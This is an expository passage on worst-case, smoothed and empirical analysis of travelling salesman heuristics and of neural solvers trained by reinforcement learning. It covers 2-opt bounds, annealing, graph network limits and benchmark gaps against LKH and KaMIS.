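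The bound is much better when the towns are points in the plane. Chandra, Karloff and Tovey showed in 1999 that the ratio can grow at least as fast as log n/log log n and no faster than log n. Brodowsky and Hougardy (2020), in *The Approximation Ratio of the 2-Opt Heuristic for the Euclidean Traveling Salesman*, proved that the lower rate is the right one. Between a thousand towns and a million, log n/log log n rises by only about half.

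| Distances | Worst 2-opt tour, as a multiple of the optimum | Best ratio of an approximation algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | √(n/2) | 3/2 − 10⁻³⁴ |
| Straight lines in the plane | Grows like log n/log log n | Anything above 1 |
| Always 1 or 2 | 3/2 | 8/7 |

Larger swaps improve the guarantee somewhat. Heimann and colleagues report that, for metric distances and a fixed k of at least 3, the approximation ratio of k-opt grows no faster than the k-th root of n. But in the plane, the growth rate is the same for every fixed k.

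### Why typical inputs behave differently

In practice, 2-opt usually makes fewer than n² swaps and ends within a few per cent of the optimum. When it starts from a greedy tour, it often beats Christofides' algorithm, although the table gives no reason to use 2-opt where Christofides' algorithm is available.

A worst-case bound has to hold for the worst map of each size, and that map may be the worst only because of a coincidence. The van's 8 km tour is a local optimum only because several swaps would leave its length exactly the same. If one of the four roads were a metre longer, one of those swaps would shorten the tour by a metre, and 2-opt would continue.

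One alternative is to average over random maps. For points spread uniformly over a square, Chandra, Karloff and Tovey showed that the expected number of swaps is polynomial and that even the worst local optimum is, on average, within a constant factor of the best tour. But *Smoothed Analysis of the 2-Opt Heuristic for the TSP under Gaussian Noise* (Künnemann, Manthey and Veenstra, 2023) points out that large random maps have special properties that real maps don't share. Real towns, for example, cluster along rivers and roads.

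Smoothed analysis is a compromise between the two. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng invented it to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time in the worst case. An adversary places the towns as awkwardly as possible, and then each town moves by a small random amount with standard deviation σ. The analysis bounds the expected performance on the resulting map.

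If 2-opt starts from a tour of length L and every swap saves at least Δ, it can make at most L/Δ swaps. A run can therefore be exponentially long only if some swaps save exponentially little, and an adversary has to balance the distances very finely to arrange that. Random noise almost always destroys the balance. By analysing pairs of related swaps, Manthey and van Rhijn (*Improved Smoothed Analysis of 2-Opt for the Euclidean TSP*, 2022) proved that the expected number of swaps in the plane is at most a constant times n⁴⁺¹ᐟ³/σ² when σ is small. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) gives polynomial bounds for k-opt.

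This explains why nobody runs into the 580-year maps by accident, but it is too loose to predict a running time. For 1,000 towns on a map two units across, with a σ of 0.01, n⁴⁺¹ᐟ³/σ² is 10¹⁷, which must still be multiplied by the constant. Observed runs usually take fewer than a million swaps.

The results on quality are weaker. Künnemann and colleagues show that the expected ratio is at most a constant times log(1/σ). They also show that the bad examples in the plane remain bad if σ is at most about 1/√n, so noise that small doesn't guarantee a constant ratio. Both of their results are about the worst local optimum on the map, which they call a pessimistic measure because 2-opt may rarely end there. Nobody has a good way to analyse where 2-opt ends, since that depends on the starting tour and every choice along the way.

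Random noise also may not be a fair model of the inputs an oracle receives in a game. The usual justification is that small disturbances in real data aren't chosen to make the solver perform badly. In the patrol game, the map stays fixed, but the value of each site depends on an attacker's mixed strategy, which the outer algorithm computes to do as much damage as possible to the defender's current routes. The attacker isn't trying to exploit the solver's weaknesses, so the worst case may never come up. But the site values aren't independent random numbers, so the smoothed bounds for 2-opt don't apply.

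### Restarts, annealing and evolution

Metaheuristics are general methods for getting a search out of local optima. They are harder to analyse than 2-opt, partly because they have no natural stopping point. The proof with the diamonds used only the fact that no swap improves the final tour. When a search is stopped after ten minutes instead, we may know nothing about its tour except the length.

The simplest metaheuristic is random restarts, which runs 2-opt from many random tours and keeps the best result. If a random start leads to a good tour with probability p, we need about 1/p starts on average. A guarantee would require proving a lower bound on p for every map, and p could be exponentially small. Even finding a second local optimum can be hard. In *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy*, Kobayashi, Kurita and Yamaguchi (2025) study problems without weights, such as Max-Cut when every link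 counts equally. One local optimum is easy to find in these problems because each step improves a whole-number score by at least 1, but they prove that finding two is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time scheme of restarts can always find a second local optimum when there is one.

Most metaheuristics also have parameters that people tune by experiment, such as population size or mutation rate. A theorem about one setting need not hold for another, and the settings that allow a proof tend to be far from the ones that perform well.

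Simulated annealing accepts every swap that shortens the tour, and it accepts a swap that lengthens the tour by δ with probability e^(−δ/T). The temperature T falls over time, which makes the search less likely to accept a longer tour. *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (Hajek, 1988) shows how slowly the temperature must fall for the search to reach an optimal tour. If the temperature after t steps is c/log(1 + t), the probability that annealing is at an optimal tour tends to 1 if and only if c is at least d, where d is the depth of the deepest local optimum that isn't a global optimum. The depth of a local optimum is how much longer the tour must temporarily become before the search can reach a tour shorter than that optimum.

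The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) gives the intuition. At temperature T, an attempt to escape a local optimum of depth d succeeds with probability about e^(−d/T). If T = c/ln(1 + t) at step t and c equals d, this probability is 1/(1 + t). The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the search always gets another chance to escape. If c is smaller than d, the sum is finite, and the search may stay trapped forever.

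But that sum grows extremely slowly. If d is 50 km, the temperature takes e⁵⁰ steps, or about 5 × 10²¹, to fall to 1 km, and even then the search accepts a swap that adds 1 km more than a third of the time. At a billion steps a second, the cooling takes about 160,000 years. A computer that checks a billion tours a second can try every tour of 20 towns in two years. Picking tours at random and keeping the best also finds the optimum eventually, with probability 1, so convergence in the limit is little reason to prefer annealing. In practice people lower the temperature much faster, so Hajek's theorem doesn't apply.

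A few guarantees exist for annealing in a limited time. *Simulated Annealing is a Polynomial-Time Approximation Scheme for the Minimum Spanning Tree* (2022) proves that, with a suitable fast cooling schedule, annealing very probably finds a spanning tree within any chosen percentage of the minimum total weight in polynomial time. However, a simple greedy method finds the minimum spanning tree exactly, and Christofides' algorithm uses it as its first step. For 100 towns with a road between every two, the greedy method sorts 4,950 roads and goes through the list once, while the bound for annealing to come within ten per cent is around 10⁷⁰ steps.

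The theory of evolutionary algorithms also deals mostly with simple problems. These algorithms start with one or more solutions, repeatedly change them at random and keep the better ones. The standard test case is OneMax, which scores a string of n bits by its number of 1s. The simplest algorithm flips each bit with probability 1/n and keeps the new string if its score is no lower. Suppose i bits are still 0. The chance of flipping one of them and nothing else is at least i/(en), so the expected wait for an improvement is at most en/i steps. Adding this up for i from n down to 1 gives about e × n × log n steps. For 100 bits the sum is about 1,400 steps, though anyone who knows the scoring rule can write down the best string without searching.

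The proof works because we know how many useful changes remain at every stage, which nobody knows for a half-improved tour of an arbitrary map. *Multiple-gain Estimation for Running Time of Evolutionary Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) therefore mostly cites studies of functions like OneMax, restricted versions of the knapsack problem and random logical formulas. *Running-time Analysis of (μ+λ) Evolutionary Combinatorial Optimization Based on Multiple-gain Estimation* (2025) cites some studies of vertex cover and the travelling salesman problem, but several of the travelling salesman studies are about special cases, such as maps where every distance is 1 or 2.

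### Do heuristics really have no analysis?

Researchers have analysed 2-opt extensively, and some local searches have good guarantees, so proofs are not limited to approximation algorithms.

If the defender has k cameras and moves one at a time until no move covers more targets, the final plan covers at least half as many targets as the best plan. To prove this, let C be the number of targets the final plan covers and OPT the number the best plan covers. We pair each installed camera with a camera from the best plan, and ask what would change if we replaced it with its partner. We would lose at most the targets that only the installed camera covers, and gain any uncovered targets that the partner would cover. No move helps, so each gain is at most the corresponding loss. The gains add up to at least OPT − C, because the best plan covers at least that many targets that the final plan misses.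 The losses add up to at most C, because no target counts towards two of them. So OPT − C is at most C, which means C is at least OPT/2.

Each move adds at least one target, so the number of moves can't exceed the number of targets. This local search therefore runs in polynomial time, and its proved ratio of 1/2 makes it an approximation algorithm, though greedy has a better ratio of 63.2 per cent. If the targets have different values, the improvements can be tiny and the search can take very many moves. The usual remedy is to accept only moves that raise the total by at least some small percentage, which limits the number of moves and lowers the ratio only slightly.

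There are similar results for other problems. In the k-median problem, a company opens k depots to minimise the total distance from its customers to their nearest depots. Vijay Arya and colleagues proved in the early 2000s that a local search that moves one depot at a time ends with a total of at most 5 times the optimum, and that moving p depots at once improves this to 3 + 2/p. For the metric travelling salesman problem, Englert and colleagues cite an old proof that nearest insertion gives a tour at most twice as long as the optimum. Nearest insertion repeatedly takes the town closest to the partial tour and inserts it where it adds the least length. If 2-opt starts from that tour, its result is also at most twice the optimum, because 2-opt only makes swaps that shorten the tour.

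The difference between an approximation algorithm and a heuristic is therefore a proof, which may come years after the method. Greedy selection was a common rule of thumb before anyone proved its bound for coverage in the 1970s. Christofides titled his 1976 report *Worst-case analysis of a new heuristic for the Travelling Salesman Problem*, and textbooks now present that heuristic as a standard example of an approximation algorithm.

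Researchers may yet find a proof of this kind for some heuristics, but for others no such proof is possible. For 2-opt with metric distances and an arbitrary starting tour, the bound of √(n/2) is exact, so no analysis can improve it.

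## Why is a guarantee harder still for a solver trained by reinforcement learning?

2-opt stops only when no swap shortens the tour, and a proof about 2-opt can use that rule. A trained network also follows a fixed rule, but the rule consists of perhaps half a million numbers, called weights, and nobody has a short description of what they do. A proof must therefore hold for every setting of the weights, show that a good setting exists, or show that training finds one. A guarantee needs the third kind of proof, which is by far the hardest.

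### How the solver builds a route

Reinforcement learning treats building a route as a series of decisions. The state is the information that matters for the rest of the route. For the travelling salesman problem, this is the set of towns already visited and the current town (Davidovich, Shtern and colleagues, 2026, *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning*). Each action chooses the next town, and its reward is minus the length of the leg, so the rewards add up to minus the length of the tour. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea for many other problems, with each reward equal to the change in the objective. In the patrol game, the reward for a stop would be the weight of the target it covers, and the state would include the distance the car can still travel.

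If we knew the best total reward still available from every state, we could find the optimal tour by always choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and future value. But a problem with d towns has (d − 1) × 2ᵈ⁻² combinations of visited towns and current town, which is about 5 million for 20 towns and 8 × 10⁶¹ for 200. A table of these values quickly becomes too large to store, so a network replaces it with a formula that takes the map as input.

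Many of these networks use attention. The network gives each site a vector, which is a list of perhaps 128 numbers. Each layer updates every site's vector using a weighted average of all the sites' vectors, with more weight on those that match it well. The network then compares a vector for the current state with each site's vector to give the site a score. It rules out sites that the car has visited or can't reach and turns the other scores into probabilities. A graph network works similarly, but each node receives vectors only from the nodes it is linked to. (A graph here means a set of nodes and links, as opposed to the neural network that processes it.)

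A standard training method is REINFORCE. The network samples a route s for a random map, and the training program measures its length L(s). If p(s) is the probability that the network produces s, then

gradient of the expected length = average of L(s) × ∇ log p(s)

where ∇ log p(s) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of s fastest. Training moves the weights a little in the direction opposite to this gradient, then repeats the process with new maps. It never needs to know the best route.

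Single samples give a noisy estimate of the gradient. Suppose the network chooses between a 10 km route and a 12 km route with equal probability. Both lengths are positive, so each update makes the sampled route less likely, even if it is the shorter one. Only the average over many samples favours the 10 km route. If we subtract a baseline of 11 km, the 10 km route counts as −1 and the 12 km route as +1, so every update makes the shorter route more likely. The average update stays the same because the probabilities of all routes add up to 1. In Kool, van Hoof and Welling's attention model of 2019, the baseline is the length of the route that an earlier copy of the network builds on the same map. Schutz and colleagues use a related training method in which a second network estimates the value of each state.

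Decoding turns the trained solver's probabilities into a route, and there are several ways to do it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next site. Sampling draws many routes at random and keeps the best. Beam search extends several partial routes at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step.

### Running time is the easy part

We can count a trained network's operations before we give it a map. For n sites, each represented by a vector of w numbers, one attention layer in a typical design needs about 12nw² multiplications to transform the vectors and 2n²w to compare and average them. With 200 sites and vectors of 128 numbers, one layer needs about 50 million multiplications, and three layers need about 150 million. Building the route takes at most 200 steps, each comparing the current state with every site, which adds about 25 million more. At a billion multiplications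 a second, the calculation takes less than a fifth of a second.

This bound holds for every map of that size, and for a fixed network it grows no faster than n². Sampling a thousand routes also takes polynomial time, since it repeats only the last part a thousand times.

We can bound training time by stopping after, say, a million updates, but this bound is useful only if we can also prove a bound on the network's quality at that point.

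A network's route can be worse than the best one for four reasons. Even the best weights may give poor routes on some maps (a representation error). Training may fail to find good weights, or may find weights that work on the training maps but not on new ones. Decoding may return a poor route even though the network gave a better one a reasonable probability. Researchers have proved results about each error, but under assumptions that prevent the results from being combined into one guarantee.

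### What a network can represent

If a graph network runs on a ring of twelve nodes and its only input is the number of links at each node, it must give every node the same answer. Every node has two links and identical surroundings, so the nodes' vectors stay equal after any number of layers.

This leads to poor solutions for some simple problems. A dominating set is a set of nodes such that every other node is linked to one of them. Four nodes are enough for the ring, but the network has to choose all twelve, three times the optimum. For vertex cover it also chooses all twelve, though six are enough. A matching is a set of links that share no nodes, and the largest one in the ring has six. The network must choose every link or none, and choosing every link isn't allowed, so it chooses none.

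Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2019), in *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems*, proved the best approximation ratios that a class of graph neural networks can guarantee. They assume that each node has at most Δ links, that a node's only input feature is its number of links, and that the number of layers doesn't grow with the graph. The best ratio is Δ + 1 for dominating set, which choosing every node also achieves, and 2 for vertex cover. For maximum matching, these networks can't guarantee any ratio. Ordinary algorithms find a maximum matching exactly in polynomial time, so this limit comes from the network's design rather than the problem's difficulty.

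As a preprocessing step, we can quickly colour the nodes with two colours so that each has at least one neighbour of the other colour. Sato and colleagues show that using the colours as an extra input improves the best ratio to (Δ + 1)/2 for both dominating set and matching. An attention network for routing doesn't have the same difficulty, because the sites' coordinates already distinguish them and every site can receive information from every other site.

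With more layers, graph networks can represent much better algorithms. *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* (Yau, Karalias and colleagues, 2023) starts from the semidefinite program for Max-Cut, in which each node has an arrow and the aim is to point the arrows of linked nodes in opposite directions. One way to solve it is to repeatedly move each arrow away from the sum of its neighbours' arrows and restore its length to 1. Each step is a layer of a graph network with particular weights. The paper makes these weights trainable, so the network can represent the original algorithm and possibly a better one.

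Yau and colleagues prove that, for any constraint satisfaction problem with a fixed number of variables per constraint, some setting of the network's weights solves the semidefinite program to within ε. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a better approximation ratio than this program gives. They state that result under the Unique Games conjecture, which an OpenAI model proved in October 2026. The network needs on the order of Φ⁴/ε⁴ layers, where Φ is roughly the space needed to write down the instance. For Max-Cut with 1,000 links, Φ is about 4,000, so an ε of 0.1 needs about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ layers, ignoring a constant factor. The networks they train are far smaller, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

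Even on random graphs, graph networks with a fixed number of layers are limited in how large an independent set (a set of nodes with no links between them) they can find. In a large random graph where every node has d links, the largest independent set contains a fraction of about 2(log d)/d of the nodes. A greedy algorithm that goes through the nodes and takes each one not linked to a node already taken finds a set about half that size. Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, shows that no graph network with a fixed number of layers can find a set larger than half the maximum, whatever its weights, its update rules or the length of its vectors. The result holds with high probability as the number of nodes tends to infinity, and the factor of one half is exact only in the limit of large d.

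The proof uses the overlap gap property. In these graphs, any two independent sets larger than about 85 per cent of the optimum share either many nodes or few, never an intermediate number. Suppose a network of fixed depth could find sets that large. Two runs with the same random numbers would give identical answers. If the second run's random numbers were then replaced one node at a time, each replacement would affect only nearby nodes, so the overlap between the answers would fall gradually and pass through the range that the property rules out. A refined version of the proof lowers the limit from 85 per cent to one half.

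The argument doesn't cover networks whose depth grows with the graph, or attention between all pairs of nodes. But researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat one half here, so a different design may not help. For Max-Cut on ordinary random graphs, however, Gamarnik notes that known message-passing algorithms get arbitrarily close to the optimum, to the precision of interest, and that the overlap gap probably doesn't occur.

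### Do the hardness results apply to trained networks?

OpenAI's proofs of October 2026 show that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 0.878 of the optimum for Max-Cut. This limit applies to a single network that uses the same weights for graphs of every size, because fixed weights are just part of the program. But people often train a separate, larger network for each size, and each finished network could run quickly even if training it took exponential time. P ≠ NP alone doesn't rule out a guarantee above 0.878 for such a series of networks.

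Complexity theorists call this kind of help advice. P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it also receives a string of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the instance. The weights of a network trained for instances of size n are such a string.

Suppose that, for every n, some network of polynomial size guaranteed 0.9 of the optimum for Max-Cut on graphs of size n. We could then test whether a logical formula has a solution by translating it into a graph with the gap described earlier, running the network for that graph's size, and checking whether the cut it returns is above the threshold. That would solve an NP-complete problem with advice, so NP would be contained in P/poly.

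We therefore need to assume that NP is not contained in P/poly. This is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, but most researchers believe it too. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if it were false, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is an infinite series of classes that build on NP, and each is thought to be harder than the last. Under this assumption, the limits on ratios apply to networks of polynomial size however long they are trained. Random sampling doesn't avoid these limits, because for each instance size there is a fixed set of random choices that works for every instance, and we could include it in the advice.

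These limits apply to the worst instance of each size, so a network may find near-optimal answers on all the maps a delivery company ever uses.

### What training finds

Even when good weights exist, training can get stuck. Suppose a solver for Max-Cut has one adjustable probability for each node and assigns the nodes to groups independently. It can represent the best cut by setting every probability to 0 or 1.

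In the graph formed by the 8 corners and 12 edges of a cube, the best cut puts neighbouring corners in opposite groups and cuts all 12 edges. Suppose training has instead reached a cut that separates neighbours within the top face and within the bottom face, but puts each bottom corner in the same group as the corner above it. This cuts only 8 edges. Moving one corner to the other group would lose two cut edges and gain one, so small changes to the probabilities make the expected cut worse and training stays where it is.

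Caramanis, Fotakis and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Solution-Samplers for Combinatorial Problems*, prove that this kind of solver can have very poor local optima, and ask whether a better design avoids them. They describe each instance and each solution by a vector of features and make these assumptions:

- The vectors have polynomial length and bounded size.
- The cost is linear in the solution's features and linear in the instance's features. For example, a tour's length is the sum of the distances, each multiplied by 1 if the tour uses that leg and 0 if it doesn't.
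- If we pick a solution uniformly at random, its features vary by at least an inverse-polynomial amount in every direction.

Under these assumptions, for any distribution of instances and any ε, the paper constructs a solver with polynomially many parameters. Some setting of the parameters has an expected cost within ε of the optimum, and polynomially many gradient updates get within ε of that setting. The theorem covers Max-Cut and the travelling salesman problem.

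The theorem doesn't prove P = NP, because the solver may be unable to produce its answers efficiently. The solver gives each tour a score and makes the tour's probability grow exponentially with that score. If the score is a large negative multiple of the tour's length, nearly all the probability goes to the shortest tours. Gradient steps can find such a setting, but drawing a tour from that distribution may be as hard as finding a short tour. A network that builds a route stop by stop is easy to sample from but hard to train with a guarantee. Caramanis and colleagues think a similar theorem for neural networks most likely can't exist, because training them is provably intractable in general.

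Davidovich and colleagues study a different kind of training, in which the solver learns to estimate the value of each state. If no estimate is off by more than e, each greedy choice is at most 2e worse than the best choice, since the estimate for the chosen state may be e too high and the estimate for the best state e too low. For a tour of d towns, if e is small enough, their bound on the total extra length is 2e(d + 2). With 20 towns and estimates accurate to within 1 km, the tour is at most 44 km longer than the best one.

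They also prove that fitted value iteration can learn such estimates. This method repeatedly samples states, improves their estimated values by looking one step ahead, and fits the formula to the improved values. The proof assumes that the formula's possible value functions form a convex set and that the fitting problem is convex, which is true for a weighted sum of fixed features but generally false for a neural network. It also assumes that each round of improving and fitting multiplies errors by at most γ, a number below 1. In their experiments, this last assumption held in more than 99 per cent of runs on maps with 12 towns.

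The final error is then, with high probability, at most ε plus 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the closest approximation that the formula allows. When γ is 0.9, the second term is ten times that error, and more training can't remove it. The running time isn't polynomial in 1/ε unless γ is bounded away from 1, which nobody can guarantee for a whole class of problems. For very small ε, the method needs as many samples as there are states, so it has no advantage over the table it was meant to replace. The analysis covers training on a single fixed map and excludes REINFORCE.

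### New maps

Training on solved examples has a limitation that reinforcement learning avoids. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that no polynomial-time program can generate every instance of an NP-hard yes-or-no problem together with its correct answer, unless NP = coNP. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers are easy to check, and most researchers believe it differs from NP.

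The proof treats the program's random choices as a certificate. Anyone who has them can rerun the program and confirm that it produces the same instance with the same answer. Every instance the program can generate therefore has an easily checked answer, whether "yes" or "no", so deciding these instances is an easier problem than the original. In an experiment with database queries, Yehuda and colleagues trained a network on generated examples. It was right on 94 per cent of new examples from the same generator, but was less accurate on an exhaustive set of small queries and on a set of larger ones.

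REINFORCE needs only the length of each sampled route, not the correct answers, so it can train a solver on any map that a program can generate. Schutz and colleagues mention this as a reason to prefer it. But testing how far the solver's routes are from optimal still requires the optimal lengths, or good bounds on them, which are difficult to obtain.

There are also bounds on how performance carries over from training to new instances. Yau and colleagues prove that about Φ⁶/ε⁴ training instances, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, are enough to bring the average training loss within ε of the average loss over the distribution, ignoring a constant and a factor for the confidence level. For the Max-Cut example with 1,000 links, that is about 4 × 10²⁵ graphs. The bound applies to the weights with the lowest training loss, and Yau and colleagues say it can't explain why ordinary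 training works.

Testing a network after training takes much less work. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 26,500 fresh maps are enough to estimate the average payoff to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence. This works for any network and any distribution, as long as the test maps come from the distribution that the network will meet in use. But the test bounds only the average, and a network that loses 0.01 on average may be losing 0.01 on every map or the full payoff of 1 on one map in a hundred.

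### What decoding loses

Suppose a network gives site A a probability of 0.6 as the first stop and site B a probability of 0.4. After A there are two equally likely ways to finish, and after B there is only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and returns a route with a probability of 0.3, although the route that starts with B has a probability of 0.4. A beam search that keeps two partial routes would find the route that starts with B, but the most probable route still may not be the best one.

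Davidovich and colleagues prove that greedy decoding would find an optimal solution if we had exact values for every state. A trained network doesn't give us exact values, but we can sample routes from it. If the best route has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a thousand samples will include it about 63 per cent of the time. But we can't calculate the probability of the best route without knowing which route it is, so we don't know how many samples to take.

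Some decoding methods do have guarantees. For Max-Cut, Yau and colleagues use Goemans and Williamson's random hyperplane, which gives a cut averaging at least 0.878 of the optimum if the vectors are close to optimal. They leave similar guarantees for other problems to future work. *Geometric Algorithms for Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints* (Karalias, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) gives a method whose answer is never worse than the expected value of the network's output, though that value may be far from the optimum.

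### An oracle's instances come from an opponent

Even a perfect bound on the average error wouldn't be enough for an oracle. In the patrol game with three targets, suppose a trained network always returns the better of routes AB and BC, never AC. It looks good when tested on attacker strategies drawn uniformly from all possible mixtures. It returns a best response two-thirds of the time, and its average payoff is 0.833, about 94 per cent of the 0.889 that an exact oracle achieves.

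The outer algorithm doesn't draw mixtures uniformly. When the defender has the routes AB and BC, it computes the equal mixture of A and C, as in the earlier example, and the network does worst on this mixture. The algorithm computes this mixture because the attacker exploits gaps in the defender's routes, which exist because the network fails to return some routes.

We could train the network further on the mixtures that the attacker has used. That might fix this case, but it would also change the network's replies, which would change the attacker's next mixtures. A bound for the old distribution of mixtures wouldn't cover the new one.

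An oracle with an additive error of ε must return a route within ε of the best one for every attacker mixture, whereas a generalisation bound covers only an average over a fixed distribution. For a small game, we could check this condition by rounding each mixture to whole percentages before giving it to the network and testing every possible input. There are 5,151 such mixtures with three targets but more than 10⁸¹ with two hundred, and testing each one requires knowing the value of the best route.

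## How good are solvers without guarantees when they are tested?

Researchers test a solver by running it on a fixed collection of instances and comparing its answers with the best known answers. They call the percentage difference the gap. If the best known tour of a map is 100 km long and the solver's tour is 102 km, the gap is 2 per cent. If the best known tour has been proved optimal, the gap is the true error. Otherwise the true error may be larger, because a shorter tour may exist.

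### Heuristics designed by people

LKH, one of the strongest heuristics for the travelling salesman problem, is Keld Helsgaun's version of a method that Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published in 1973. It is a k-opt search that usually exchanges up to five legs at a time and considers only a few promising neighbours for each town. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, ran it on 228 maps with up to 100,000 towns, allowing a third of a second per town. Its tours were on average 0.03 per cent longer than the best known ones, and 0.08 per cent longer on the maps with at least 10,000 towns. The nearest-site rule's tours on the same maps were on average 26 per cent longer than the best known ones.

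The proved ratios do not predict this. Even for points in the plane, k-opt has no constant approximation ratio for any fixed k, and the polynomial-time algorithms that can guarantee a tour within 1 per cent of optimal are far too slow to use.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCO*, also measured a gap of 0.03 per cent for LKH on 29 maps with 1,002 to 18,512 towns. The optimal tours are known, so this is the true error. In a faster mode, LKH came within 1.22 per cent of the optimum on the largest of these maps in five seconds. On 19 harder maps with 10,000 to 10 million towns, its average gap was 2.89 per cent with an hour for each map.

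Proven guarantees and measured results differ even more for independent sets. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the largest independent set in every graph. KaMIS, the leading heuristic, combines local search with reductions, which shrink the graph while keeping at least one optimal solution. For example, a node with only one link can always join the set, because if an optimal set contains its neighbour, swapping the two keeps the set the same size. Feng and colleagues found that the sets from KaMIS were on average 1.5 per cent smaller than the best known sets on their easier graphs and 2.7 per cent smaller on their harder ones.

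KaMIS appears to beat the conjectured limit for polynomial-time algorithms on random graphs, probably because the formula for that limit is inaccurate for graphs of the size tested. The limit is half the size of the largest independent set, and the formula, n(log d)/d for n nodes with d links each, gives about 461 when n is 10,000 and d is 100. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) reports that KaMIS found independent sets of 671 nodes on average. The formula is doubtful here because even a greedy algorithm that always takes the node with the fewest remaining links found 614. Wu and colleagues also note that a theorem behind the conjecture assumes more than e²⁰ (about 485 million) links per node.

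### Learned solvers against strong baselines

Wu and colleagues gave learned solvers favourable conditions. They trained each network on 4,000 graphs of the same kind as the test graphs, allowed it up to 96 hours on powerful graphics processors, and kept the best of 20 samples. KaMIS ran on a single processor thread for at most 24 hours. The random graphs had between 100 and 10,000 nodes.

On small, sparse graphs the results were almost equal. With 300 nodes and 10 links per node, KaMIS found independent sets of 94.4 nodes on average, and LwD, a solver trained by reinforcement learning, found sets of 94.3. With 1,000 nodes and 100 links per node, KaMIS averaged 66.6, LwD 63.9 and the greedy algorithm 60.6. DIFUSCO, which uses a diffusion model (the kind of network used to generate images), averaged 55.4. None of the learned solvers could complete training on graphs of 10,000 nodes within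 the limits.

One neural network, LTFT, learned to behave much like the greedy algorithm. It adds one node at a time, and on most of the denser random graphs it chose a node with the fewest remaining links more than 85 per cent of the time. Its results were within about 2 per cent of the greedy algorithm's on the larger graphs. Most methods, including the greedy algorithm, did about equally well on two collections of real networks, so those graphs were too easy to reveal differences between the methods.

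Feng and colleagues compared solvers on eight problems, allowing an hour for each instance. The table gives the average percentage gaps on their harder instances. The gap is the difference between the solver's answer and the best one, divided by the larger of the two, so a tour twice as long as the best has a gap of 50 per cent. Failure to return a valid answer counts as a gap of 100 per cent.

| Problem | Size of the harder instances | Leading classical solver | Best learned solver | Best program by a language model |
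|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 10,000–10 million towns | 2.89 | 21.34 | 32.00 |
| Vehicle routing with load limits | 3,000–30,000 customers | 6.74 | 11.35 | 6.52 |
| Independent set | 1,150–4,000 nodes | 2.65 | 5.24 | 4.02 |
| Dominating set | 1–4.3 million nodes | 0.63 | 100 | 5.71 |
| Facility location | 2,000 sites, 2,000 customers | 0.01 | 55.35 | 7.41 |
| k-median with capacity limits | 10,510–498,378 sites | 0.32 | 100 | 70.64 |
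| Job-shop scheduling | 10–100 jobs, 20–60 machines | 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Steiner tree (cheapest network linking given points) | 64–4,096 nodes | 0.50 | 13.10 | 5.82 |

The facility location and dominating set rows are biased towards the classical solver, Gurobi, because the reference answers came from running Gurobi for two hours. Gurobi and the classical solvers for scheduling and Steiner trees are exact, but here they had to stop after an hour even if they had not proved their answer optimal.

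Learned solvers did best on scheduling, where the best of them came within about 1 per cent in roughly a minute, while the exact solver used the whole hour. For routing, the networks had no such speed advantage. On the map with 18,512 towns, LKH needed five seconds, while a network called SIL had a gap of 5.6 per cent after 41 seconds. Another network, LEHD, had a gap of 30 per cent after 79 minutes.

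Ba and colleagues tested published networks on their 228 maps without retraining or extra search. L2R, the best of the networks that build a tour in one pass, had an average gap of 8 per cent. DRHG, which repeatedly removes and rebuilds parts of a tour, reached 1.7 per cent but took an average of 13 to 50 minutes per map, depending on map size. Ba and colleagues argue that many earlier claims to beat classical heuristics relied on weak baselines or unsuitable settings. For example, when they changed one setting of LKH, its gap on the largest maps fell from 0.08 to 0.05 per cent and it finished sooner.

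The best evidence for learned solvers comes from smaller problems with constraints that are hard to satisfy. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies tours that must reach each customer within a time window, where even finding a valid tour is NP-hard. Its network, CaR, builds several tours and repairs them in at most 20 steps. On 10,000 instances with 100 customers each, CaR took 2.4 minutes and failed to find a valid tour for 0.02 per cent of them, while LKH took 1.4 days and failed on 0.13 per cent. CaR's tours were 0.15 per cent longer on average than LKH's. The times aren't directly comparable because CaR ran on a graphics processor.

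CaR also beat OR-Tools, Google's general optimisation software, on a delivery problem that combines load limits, returns, time windows and route-length limits. With 100 customers, its routes were 2.4 per cent shorter, and it took 19 seconds for 1,000 instances, while OR-Tools took 3.5 hours. This fits Schutz and colleagues' view that the case for reinforcement learning is stronger for problems that lack a powerful solver. The travelling salesman problem is about the hardest problem for a network to compete on, because people have worked on heuristics for it for decades.

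### Larger and different instances

Bi and colleagues trained CaR's network on problems with 100 customers, where its routes were 2.4 per cent shorter than those of OR-Tools. When they tested the same network on 200 customers, it was still much faster than OR-Tools, but its routes were 2.1 per cent longer.

LEHD's performance drops much more. Its reported gap is 0.72 per cent on a standard set of random maps, which are of the same size and kind as its training maps. Feng and colleagues measured gaps of 10 per cent on their easier maps and 77 per cent on their harder ones, though the second figure includes maps for which LEHD returned no tour within the hour.

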